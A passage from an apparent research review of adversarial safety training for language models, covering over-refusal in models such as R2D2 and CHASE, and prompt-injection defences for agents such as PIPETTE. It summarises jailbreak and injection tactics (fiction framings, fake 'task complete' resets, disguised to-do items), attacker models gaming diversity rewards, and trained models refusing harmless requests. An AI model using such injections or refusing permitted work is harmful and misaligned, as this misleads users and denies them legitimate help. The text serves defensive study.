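Attack strength also affects the result. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, with different values of ε and β. At one extreme the model was highly robust but useless, and at the other it was slightly more useful than the original but less robust. They report that larger shifts gave more robustness and less usefulness, but a passage in their appendix gives the opposite order for ε. The effect of any particular strength is therefore unclear. Their account of β is consistent. Lowering β requires a larger gap between the replies, and as it fell from 0.5 to 0, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from about 0.38 to 0.25, the score expected from guessing.

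Xhonneux and colleagues found that Gemma trained using CAPO with a single attack step was about as robust as Gemma trained with ten steps, and slightly less useful. That is encouraging after the image results, but they tested only one model against one text attack.

### Refusing to tell a story

To test whether training had made models refuse even harmless requests, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 of them, such as a demand for a story or for instructions on building a bike, in the same commanding style as the harmful requests used in training. The R2D2 model answered 17. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, answered 39 before training, 26 after CAT and 36 after CAPO. Gemma and Mistral still answered all 40 after CAT.

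R2D2's training included a utility term, and 224 of the 256 examples in each batch were ordinary, but this didn't protect it. The model seems to have learned to refuse a style of sentence. It refused curt commands but accepted the same requests, including harmful ones, when Xhonneux and colleagues phrased them politely.

The damage did not show up on standard benchmarks. Evaluators usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. Without it, the R2D2 model scored 61.7%, slightly above the comparable Zephyr model's 60.3%. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, while Zephyr refused none. After continuous training, Zephyr refused 217, so the newer method had not fixed the problem on that model.

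Stronger evidence comes from a later comparison in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It tested LLM-LAT, a form of latent adversarial training in which the attack alters the model's internal activations. The trained models refused nearly all harmful requests. But on 250 harmless prompts that merely look unsafe, Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 92.4% to answering 0.4% (one prompt), and Qwen2.5-7B went from 94.8% to 55.2%. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one with the same care, but answering only one harmless prompt in 250 is still a training collapse. The difference between the two models also suggests that a recipe that is tolerable on one model can ruin another.

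Later work on continuous attacks still pairs an adversarial loss with a utility loss, which Fu and Wang describe as preserving the original model's usefulness.

### When attacker and defender learn together

In all of these experiments the trainers fixed the attack procedure in advance. Liu and colleagues' own method, Self-RedTeam, lets the attacker learn too. One language model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, disguising a harmful request as innocent or making a harmless one look suspicious. As defender, it replies to the rewritten request. In each role it first writes out reasoning that the other role can't see. A separate judge model then labels the request and the reply as harmful or harmless, and labels whether the reply is a refusal.

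The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the exact opposite, so it can win by getting the defender either to give a harmful reply or to refuse a harmless request. It also loses reward if it rewrites a harmless request into a harmful one, or the reverse.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, then the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, which scores −1, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. But a defender that refuses everything never scores below 0, so the defender would do better by switching to refusal, and the two would not be in equilibrium.

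The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything. If the attacker sends only requests for which no reply scores better than a refusal, a defender that always refuses can't raise its score and the attacker can't lower it. They are in equilibrium, but the model is useless. Liu and colleagues made half of their 26,000 starting requests harmless to stop the defender from winning this way.

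The Self-RedTeam experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared the method with training only one side. When the attacker trained alone against a fixed defender, it kept a high success rate but its attacks became less varied. GPT-4o sorted them by a list of 35 tactics and put 86.3% under a single tactic, even though the starting requests were diverse. In Self-RedTeam, no tactic exceeded 30%. The lone attacker also cheated more by changing whether a request was harmful, and the share of its rewrites that kept the original intent dropped to around 60%. Wallace and colleagues saw the same loss of variety when they trained early versions of GPT-Red against a single defender, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

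A defender trained alone on a fixed set of attacks quickly reached near-perfect scores against them, but improved much less on a separate set of disguised harmful requests. On that separate set, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-14B was 74.2% before training, 51.4% after defender-only training and 27.2% after self-play.

Self-play didn't protect conversational quality. The 14-billion-parameter model's replies beat a stronger model's in 36.9% of comparisons before training, 22.5% after defender-only training and 21.0% after self-play. Mixing in examples of the model's own ordinary replies raised the self-play figure to 38.1%, but also raised the attack success rate from 27.2% to 37.2%. Liu and colleagues adopted this mixture as their final method.

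After self-play without the hidden reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of harmless requests written to look harmful, compared with 93.6% after the full method. Liu and colleagues credit the hidden reasoning for the difference, but I'm less sure, because the full method also includes the ordinary replies. On Qwen2.5-14B, where their results separate the two, hidden reasoning raised the share of answered requests from 94.8% to 95.5%, and the ordinary replies raised it to 96.9%.

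Training one model in two opposed roles is also delicate. Liu and colleagues rescaled the rewards separately for attacker and defender before each update, and found this critical for a single model to learn from both. Each published curve averages three runs of about 200 training steps. These runs are too short to show whether the balance between the two roles would last through a large developer's much longer runs.

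### Warning signs during a run

The most useful check is a second attack that is not used in training. For image models, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on a single batch of training images after each epoch, which takes almost no compute. If accuracy under this attack suddenly drops, the run has collapsed. In one run, stopping at that point left the network with 38.9% accuracy under the full attack, compared with 0% if training had continued. The network had trained for less time, and its accuracy on unattacked images was 71.1% instead of 85.2%.

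A language-model trainer can do something similar by running a different family of jailbreak on a few dozen requests at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). A sudden improvement against the training attack is suspicious if there is no matching improvement against the other one. Monitoring with continuous attacks would save money, but the evidence for it is limited. Xhonneux and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation (0.99) between a model's loss under these attacks and its loss under a text-based search, though their p-value implies that they compared only about four models. If training also uses continuous attacks, monitoring with them will miss the same weaknesses. Testing with a second attack won't reveal weaknesses to a third, so a blind defender should choose a second attack as unlike the training attack as possible.

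Robust overfitting can be detected only on examples the model wasn't trained on. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured the model's resistance to attack on them throughout the run, and kept the checkpoint that did best. That checkpoint got 46.9% of attacked test images wrong, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images themselves. A language-model trainer who copies this method would need to select on more than jailbreak resistance, because a checkpoint that refuses every request would score highest.

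Refusals therefore need tracking at the same checkpoints. R2D2's case shows that the test prompts should be harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful training data, sent through the same chat template as users' messages. It also helps to plot the toward, away and utility terms separately, because their sum can keep falling while the away term sinks and the utility term rises. The model then becomes less useful in exchange for meaningless gains in safety.

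When the attacker is also learning, its success rate is a poor guide to whether training is going well. Liu and colleagues' lone attacker kept succeeding while its attacks became nearly all alike. A trainer can periodically sort a sample of attacks by tactic and track the share that use the most common one, along with the share of rewritten requests that keep their original intent. Counting different wordings would miss the loss of variety, because an attacker can reword one tactic indefinitely.

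A single successful training run is weak evidence that a recipe is stable. Wong and colleagues trained digit classifiers ten times with an older version of the one-step attack, changing only the random seed. Accuracy under the multi-step attack averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, so some runs produced robust networks and others produced networks with almost no resistance. Their own version of the one-step attack averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. Few developers can afford ten full training runs of a large language model, but they can repeat a recipe on a small one before they commit to it.

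## Experiments on usefulness: refusals and lost skills

A model can get through training without collapsing and still refuse harmless requests or answer them less well. R2D2, for example, refused harmless commands that were phrased curtly. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found similar damage, and much of it has a common cause.

### The refusal shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The training set contains harmful requests in plain words, harmful requests disguised as fiction, and harmless requests in plain words. The model could fit all of these examples by judging whether each request is harmful, or by refusing plainly harmful requests and anything fictional. The two rules give different results only for harmless fiction, such as a request for help with a murder mystery, and the training set contains none. Both rules therefore get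 the same score in training, and the second may be easier to learn.

Role-play and commands inside documents can cause the same problem. If every command in an agent's training documents is malicious, an agent that refuses any document containing a command fits the data perfectly. It will then also refuse when a user asks it to follow the setup steps in a file. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report that models trained to handle conflicting instructions often learn a similar rule, such as "if you see a password, refuse".

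Models without any adversarial training also react to wording. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) paraphrased 2,000 borderline but harmless prompts and found that ordinary models sometimes refused one wording and accepted a close paraphrase. Under a fixed safety instruction, refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen2.5-7B to 62.2% for the much older Llama 2 13B. To measure what adversarial training adds, researchers need to test the same model before and after that training.

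### CHASE and its refusals of fiction

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained an attacking model to rewrite harmful requests without showing it a single jailbreak. Its reward is a product of two scores:

$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}$$

S_bypass is zero if the target model refuses, and otherwise the average of how specific and how convincing the answer is. I_intent measures how far the answer fulfils the original harmful request, so the attacker gets little reward for making the request innocent. Guided only by this reward, the attacker came to use fiction, personas, hypothetical scenarios and academic framings.

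The defending model, Llama-3.1-8B, then trained in two stages. The reinforcement-learning stage used about 800 harmful requests in their original wording and about 800 successful rewrites. The reward was 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with a bonus for a well-reasoned refusal that pointed to safe information. It had no harmless prompts, so refusing always earned more. Markasserithodi and colleagues expected the model to stay helpful anyway, because they froze its original weights and trained only a small add-on.

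After this stage the model refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none. The researchers then fine-tuned it on refusals of the rewrites, refusals of the original requests, and helpful answers to ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca collection. They describe the mix as one harmful example to one harmless, but also say the three parts were equal, which would make it two to one. Neither stage deliberately included harmless requests in the framings the attacker used.

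The training did improve safety. On five kinds of attack not used in it, the average score for harmful answers fell from 0.479 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers replaced the attacker's rewrites with attacks from PAIR, an existing automated method, the average fell only to 0.342.

The trained model refused none of 100 new Alpaca prompts. That test can't reveal the shortcut, because its prompts come from the same collection as the harmless training examples. XSTest can, because it consists of 250 harmless prompts that look unsafe, in ten types of 25, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The model correctly refused 99% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 44.4% of the harmless ones:

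| Type of harmless prompt | Answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96 |
| Definitions | 76 |
| Historical events | 68 |
| Homonyms (one word with a violent and a harmless sense) | 44 |
| Nonsensical discrimination against a real group | 44 |
| Real discrimination against a nonsensical group | 40 |
| Safe targets (a violent verb with a harmless object) | 28 |
| Figurative language | 24 |
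| Privacy of fictional characters | 16 |
| Safe contexts, such as games and stories | 8 |

The paper doesn't report an XSTest score for the model before training, but the same base model answered over 90% of such prompts in Liu and colleagues' tests, so most of these refusals probably began after training.

Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern, arguing that the model refuses fiction and role-play because most jailbreaks use them. They cite a 2023 study by Liu, Deng and colleagues in which 98% of jailbreak prompts collected online used some form of pretending. They also quote XSTest's creators, who suggest that refusing requests for unsafe responses in fictional settings may be worthwhile if it eliminates simple jailbreaks.

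The 98% figure is the share of jailbreaks that involve pretending, but a developer deciding whether to refuse fiction needs the share of fictional requests that are jailbreaks, which can be far smaller. If 10 of 10,000 requests are jailbreaks and 2% of the others involve fiction or role-play, refusing all fiction stops about 10 jailbreaks and turns away about 200 harmless requests. These numbers are invented, and they would be different for a service with few writers and many attackers, but the defence needs real numbers of this kind and has none. XSTest's suggestion also concerns requests for *unsafe* responses, whereas these 250 prompts have safe answers.

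The model's results fit the defence even less well. Of the 139 prompts the model wrongly refused, only 44 belong to the two plainly fictional types (games and stories, and the privacy of fictional characters). Violent words used in a harmless sense better explain many of the rest. Refusing fiction also did not eliminate simple jailbreaks, as a set of hand-written role-play prompts still succeeded 27.8% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the model classifies requests by their framing and not by the user's intent.

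It also lost ability in areas unrelated to fiction. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, its score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Most of the loss was in mathematics, science and the humanities, while coding and extracting information from text held up well. Two further rounds of attack and defence lowered the harmful-answer score to 0.115, but the results for those rounds cover only attacks, so their effect on usefulness is unknown.

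### Why knowledge tests miss refusals

Developers often check for lost skills with an exam such as MMLU. In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared such an exam with a test of refusals. They applied seven jailbreak defences to seven models, all now old, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Five of the defences filter or alter the prompt, and two fine-tune the model, one on synthetic examples of safe preferences and the other to remove harmful knowledge. None is adversarial training in the sense used here, but the study shows good and bad ways to measure a defence's side effects.

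Llama 2's accuracy on 570 MMLU questions fell from 31% to 2% when a defence added text to the prompt. This was the largest loss in the exam results, but it is weak evidence of lost knowledge, because Mai and colleagues required answers in a set format and marked anything else as wrong. On an older Mistral model, a fine-tuned defence raised accuracy from 18% to 50%, which they attribute to better formatting rather than greater intelligence. These scores are therefore an unreliable measure of knowledge, although the format does matter when a program has to process the answer.

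The opposite error is more dangerous for someone judging a defence. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on safe preferences lowered its exam accuracy only from 66% to 62%, but its refusals on 500 prompts that merely looked harmful rose from 19% to 95%. Attacks, which had succeeded less than 5% of the time before the fine-tuning, succeeded about one percentage point more often after it. The 95% may overstate the harm, because half of the prompts were labelled "controversial" and the evaluators counted any answer that began with an apology as a refusal. Even so, a developer who checked only the exam accuracy would not have noticed that the model had become nearly unusable.

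A multiple-choice exam can miss refusals because few of its questions resemble an attack. A model can choose the right answer to a chemistry question, yet refuse when a user asks about the same chemical in a story. Testing without the chat template can also hide refusals, as it did with R2D2.

### Training recovery instead of a stock refusal

Standard adversarial training often teaches the model to reproduce a fixed refusal. In Adversarial Self-Distillation, Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead let the model write its own answer to an attack, and that answer may begin by complying. They give a frozen copy of the model the same harmful request without the attack's disguise. At each word of the answer, they train the attacked model towards the copy's probabilities for the next word. Even partway through a harmful answer, the copy may give some probability to refusing, so the attacked model can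 learn to stop complying.

The loss at each word measures how far the attacked model's probabilities p are from the frozen copy's probabilities q:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here v runs over the possible next words. Let K be the expected total of these losses over the rest of the answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that the two models' chances of eventually refusing differ by at most √(K/2). If K is 0.02, they differ by at most 10 percentage points. This bound helps only if the frozen copy itself tends to refuse eventually. Also, the loss the researchers use in practice only approximates K.

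They compared the results with those of Hu and colleagues' method, which uses more varied attacks but trains the model to give a fixed refusal. The attack column below gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of five attack methods succeeded. The other columns give the percentages of questions answered correctly and harmless prompts answered.

| Model and training | Broken by any attack | MMLU | XSTest |
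|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Hu and colleagues' method | 44 | 77.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-distillation | 14 | 78.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100 | 63.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues' method | 47 | 63.1 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-distillation | 8 | 63.3 | 44.0 |

Learning to recover made both models much harder to attack and hardly changed their exam scores. But it didn't solve over-refusal, and on Qwen it made the problem worse than Hu and colleagues' method did. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 0% to 92% on requests for harmless definitions, and from 12% to 92% on prompts about games and other safe contexts. CHASE's model still answered most of the definition requests. The comparison is rough because the base models and training attacks differ, but it suggests that refusing fiction is only one of several shortcuts a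 model can learn.

The form of the refusals also changed. Nearly all of Qwen's were indirect, and some contained useful content. One described ending a Python process as inappropriate, then gave the commands for doing it. This is less harmful to the user than a flat refusal, but a programmer would still find it strange.

Self-distillation also trains on harmless prompts, as an anchor to keep the model's answers close to those of its frozen copy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues removed this anchor in a one-round experiment on Llama. The model answered 75.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts with the anchor and none without it. An anchor was also essential when they trained the model to copy fixed refusals instead, as it answered 40.4% with one and 1.2% without.

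The anchor's contents may matter as well. In the full Llama run, half of the 1,000 anchor prompts were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, while Qwen's anchor used ordinary conversations. Llama lost 36 percentage points on XSTest and Qwen lost 52.8. This fits the account of the shortcut given above, but the runs also differed in model, learning rate and instructions to the frozen copy, so the comparison doesn't show that the anchor caused the difference.

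### Matching the model's internal state

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, don't use a written refusal as a target at all. They pair a clean request with a disguised version and train the model to have the same internal activations for both, just before it starts to answer:

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(\text{disguised})[\ell,t]-h_{\theta_0}(\text{clean})[\ell,t]\big\|^2$$

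The vector h[ℓ,t] holds the activations at layer ℓ and position t, θ is the model in training, and θ₀ is the original model. The positions are usually about six formatting tokens that end the user's message and open the model's turn. If the original model would refuse the clean request, the trained model should refuse the disguised one. In principle the same target also preserves helpfulness, because the trained model should answer a harmless request normally even in a suspicious disguise. But the jailbreak training used about 100 disguised harmful requests and 100 plain harmless ones, so here too it included no disguised harmless requests.

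The defence worked well against an attacker that Shah and colleagues trained separately against each model. For Qwen3-8B, the attacker's success rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. The output-based alternative, which trains the model to reproduce its original written answers, left it at 30%. But the defence lowered MMLU scores more than the alternative did. Qwen3-8B fell from 80.3% to 75.0% with the defence, compared with 79.3% with the alternative, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 83.1% to 75.2%, compared with 80.7%. An exam can therefore detect some of the damage, even though it is a poor test for over-refusal.

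For prompt injections, Shah and colleagues also measured how often a model both resisted the attack and completed the user's task at least once in eight attempts. On Qwen3-1.7B, the new method raised this from 44.4% to 67.6%. On GPT-OSS-20B, it cut the attacker's success from 100% to 37.0% but left the share of completed tasks at 39.8%, while the output-based alternative stopped fewer attacks but raised that share to 68.5%. A developer who saw only the attack success rates would choose the wrong method for many users. This is even clearer with Phi-4-reasoning. The output-based method gave it a lower attack success rate than the new method did, but reduced its accuracy on one set of clean tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

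### Making refusal a wrong answer

Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed the tasks and the reward. IH-Challenge trains a model to give system instructions the highest priority, then the developer's, then the user's, and last any text that a tool returns. A typical task gives this model, the defender, a high-priority instruction, such as to reply in valid JSON or include the word "kiwi". An attacking model then writes a low-priority message meant to make the defender break that instruction, tests it on the current defender, and revises it. A short Python program checks the defender's reply.

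A stock refusal fails these tasks because it isn't valid JSON and doesn't mention kiwis. It can still pass others, such as keeping a PIN secret. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the attacker makes a harmless request look forbidden and any refusal counts as a failure. In one, the model holds a password that its instructions explicitly describe as not confidential. The CHASE training lacked examples like these, in which a request looks like an attack but should be answered.

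They trained GPT-5-Mini on different combinations of tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Training tasks | Resists conflicting instructions | Avoids over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| All except those that penalise refusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Combined instructions and strict-format tasks only | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

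Leaving out the tasks that penalise refusal made the model 1.6 points more robust and 16 points less helpful. The run in the last row also left those tasks out, but its helpfulness was much better. It also left out the simple single-instruction tasks, some of which a model can pass by refusing. The loss of helpfulness therefore seems to come from a mix of tasks that often rewards refusal and seldom penalises it.

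The full mix largely preserved ordinary skill. GPT-5-Mini scored 83% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, both before and after training. Human testers who could revise their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. But the model's chat answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and its score for answering in a style that users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its score on a separate over-refusal test fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.90. On IH-Challenge's own over-refusal test, its score rose from 0.79 to 1.00, but this is weaker evidence because the training tasks closely resemble that test.

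### Where the cost comes from

Most of the over-refusal in these experiments comes from poor targets and rewards, not from the use of attacks. The best evidence comes from comparisons that keep adversarial training but change what accompanies it. Removing the harmless anchor took Llama from answering 75.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts to answering none, and removing the penalty for refusal lowered GPT-5-Mini's helpfulness by 16 points. The Llama 3 model that refused 95% of harmless-looking prompts also supports this conclusion, because its developers had fine-tuned it on safety preferences without training on attacks.

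Attacks make the problem more likely. They fill the training data with requests that share conspicuous surface features and the same right response, and a stronger attacker will produce more requests with whichever features work. The remedy is therefore to disguise harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones and reward the model for answering them. Liu and colleagues did this in self-play, and their version of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for CHASE, still answered over 90% of harmless requests written to look harmful.

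Better examples won't prevent all loss of usefulness. The theoretical trade-off remains when a harmless user and an attacker send identical words. The lower exam scores after activation training and the drop in GPT-5-Mini's chat quality suggest that skills can also suffer without any increase in refusals. Even the best-designed of these rewards did not prevent the drop in chat quality. A second run on the same tasks without the attacker would be needed to measure how much of that drop the attacks caused.

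## Experiments on transfer: does training on found attacks stop unseen ones?

Developers can train a model only on attacks found before release, and they hope it will then resist others too. If it does, a defender who doesn't know which attacks to expect should train on everything found by the attacking model that succeeds most often. The PIPETTE study (He et al.) tested this policy on agents that face indirect prompt injection. In three of four comparisons, the agent trained against the attacker that broke more training tasks was the easier one to hijack.

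### The larger haul

The study used two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each is a language model that learns to write injections through reinforcement learning, earning a reward when the target agent carries out the planted instruction. The 560 training tasks came from AgentDyn, a benchmark that simulates shopping, GitHub work and daily errands. Each task combined a user's request with an attacker's goal. Both attackers trained for 250 steps against a target with fixed weights. He and colleagues saved every injection that worked at any point in a run, then trained the target on them.

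Against Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. PISmith also yielded more working injections, 7,132 compared with 4,282. The two were closer on Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith broke 27.32% of the tasks and yielded 1,783 injections, and RL-Hammer broke 25.18% and yielded 1,671.

He and colleagues trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent is shown the injection and learns to copy the actions that the untrained agent took without it. In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions and earns a reward only if it completes the user's task and doesn't carry out the attacker's. Both methods also included clean tasks.

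The test tasks came from AgentDojo, another agent benchmark, and the three test attacks were not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of chat messages. TAP and genetic search are adaptive attacks. In both, one language model keeps rewriting the injection and another scores how close each attempt came to succeeding, for up to about 250 attempts per task. TAP explores a tree of rewrites and drops weak branches, while genetic search mutates a varied population of injections.

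The table gives the worst-case ASR, which is the highest of the three success rates on 40 tasks, and the share of 97 clean tasks that each agent completed. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training method | Worst-case ASR, RL-Hammer's attacks | Worst-case ASR, PISmith's attacks | Clean tasks, before training | Clean tasks, RL-Hammer's attacks | Clean tasks, PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
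| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 61.86 | 54.64 | 60.82 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0 | 12.5 | 61.86 | 49.48 | 53.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 40.21 | 29.90 | 25.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0 | 20.0 | 40.21 | 15.46 | 16.49 |

PISmith's collection gave worse protection in every row except fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, but most of the gaps are small. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and PISmith's collection did worse by one task in one row and two in another, and better by one task on fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. The largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks with PISmith's collection against 11, a count that Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* also gives. Even that gap is slightly under two standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

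The study gives good reason to doubt that training on more successful attacks protects a model better, because PISmith broke twice as many training tasks on Qwen3-4B but led to little or no extra protection. It gives much weaker reason to think that training on more successful attacks does harm.

Another possible explanation for the largest gap is that training on PISmith's attacks changed Qwen3-4B less. The agent trained this way did worst under attack but kept nearly all of its usefulness on clean tasks. Llama doesn't fit this explanation, because after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks it did worse both under attack and on clean tasks.

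These comparisons also don't show whether training left an agent worse off than before. On the same 40 tasks, genetic search hijacked untrained Llama 17.5% of the time, and TAP did so 7.5% of the time. Both rates are below the worst-case rates of 25.0% and 27.5% after reinforcement learning. But those worst-case rates may have come from ChatInject, which hijacked untrained Llama on 30.48% of a larger set of 420 tasks.

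### What the agents lost

Fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks did the most damage to the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. He et al. suggest that fine-tuning shows the agent a correct series of actions but gives it no feedback once it departs from them. If the agent becomes more likely to stop when a document contains a command, the training doesn't correct it.

Reinforcement learning does give feedback on the agent's own actions, and it preserved more usefulness than fine-tuning in all four comparisons. Llama's usefulness still fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. He and colleagues think the single reward at the end of a task is partly responsible, because it doesn't show which step went wrong.

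These losses make the attack results harder to interpret. Fine-tuned agents had lower worst-case ASRs than agents trained by reinforcement learning on the same attacks. But an agent that abandons most of its work gives an attacker fewer chances to succeed, so some of the fine-tuned Llama agents' apparent robustness may just reflect their inability to complete tasks.

### Many wordings, few strategies

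He et al. attribute the small benefit of PISmith's larger collection, relative to its size, to low strategy coverage, meaning that the collection contained few distinct ways of attacking. Rewarding an attacker for every success does not encourage it to find a second method once one works. For example, it can write injections for task after task that all tell the agent the user's request is already complete. Training on thousands of these injections may teach the agent to resist only that claim.

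Both attackers had safeguards against repetition, but those safeguards measured wording. PISmith received a bonus for less predictable word choices, which shrank once its average success passed a threshold. RL-Hammer can receive a reward for injections that differ in their words or their embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). Its developers reported that the attacker earned this reward by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same strategy.

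To measure strategies directly, He and colleagues had a small language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An embedding model turned each description into a vector. The researchers then looked for a small set of reference vectors, called a dictionary, from which they could approximately rebuild all the descriptions:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}$$

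Each column of X is one description, and each of the 32 columns of D is one reference strategy. Each column of D has length at most 1. Γ records how much of each reference strategy goes into each description. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the descriptions. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in Γ, with weight α, and this favours explanations that combine only a few strategies. One reference strategy is to pretend that the current task is finished and then reset the agent's instructions. Another is to disguise the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's own to-do list.

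For each new injection, the method finds the reference strategies that best rebuild its description. A larger language model then rates how fully those strategies explain the injection, and He and colleagues rescale this rating to an explainability score from 0 to 1. A reworded attack should score near 1, and a new kind of attack near 0.

At nine points in each run, He and colleagues built a dictionary from all the injections found so far and scored how well it explained ChatInject's attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two points. This fits the idea that both attackers soon stopped finding new strategies.

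The downward drift also reveals a weakness in the measure, because adding to a collection can't remove strategies already in it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may come to dominate the dictionary. They haven't checked the rating model's scores against human judgments.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward for successful attacks that the current dictionary explains poorly:

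$$r_{\text{cov}} = A\,(1-E)$$

A is again 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's task, and E is the injection's explainability score. Multiplying by A stops the attacker from earning this reward with strange text that doesn't work.

If the dictionary stayed fixed, the attacker could find one successful strategy outside it and repeat that strategy for the rest of training. He et al. therefore rebuild the dictionary every 25 steps. They keep the records of earlier strategies, so the attacker gains little by returning to them, and add only successful injections that scored below 0.5.

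This attacker broke 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama, more than either other attacker. Training on its attacks also gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 20.0% on Qwen3-4B and 10.0% on Llama, and after fine-tuning they were 2.5% and 5.0%. Fine-tuned Llama completed 29.90% of clean tasks, ten points below the untrained model but nearly twice as many as when it was fine-tuned on either of the other attack collections.

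The explanation from He and colleagues fits these results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. PIPETTE's attacker also collected the most injections, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, so this time the largest collection produced the best defender. It also trained on 12 tasks per step, while the other attackers trained on four. Over 250 steps, that is 3,000 task visits compared with 1,000. He and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling, and they don't claim that low coverage is the only cause of the gap. Running the same attacker without the coverage reward would have been a cleaner test.

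PIPETTE also changes how the defending agent learns. Before each action, the agent writes down whether the latest document tries to redirect it and whether its planned action serves the user's request. During training, it receives feedback on each token y (a word or part of a word) that it writes:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y\mid\text{told to follow the injection})}$$

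He and colleagues can calculate this because they know exactly where the injection is during training. They take the agent's answer, written without either hint, and calculate how likely the model would have been to write each token with each hint. A positive value means the token fits better with ignoring the attack.

The full method slightly raised the share of clean tasks completed, to 64.95% on Qwen3-4B and 41.24% on Llama. However, much of the resistance to ChatInject came from ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks, which cut the attack's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 46.19% to 3.57%. The full method's additions reduced it further, to 1.43%. They improved usefulness more, raising the share of users' tasks completed under ChatInject from 45.48% to 58.10%.

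He and colleagues then compared the full method with two existing defences. Meta-SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that serve the user over hijacked ones, using hand-designed injections. SecOPD trains it to imitate a teacher that sees the document without the injection. These are the results of the two adaptive attacks, as percentages of the same 40 tasks:

| Model and defence | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search | User's task completed, genetic search |
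|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0 | 70.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in training only | 50.0 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 |

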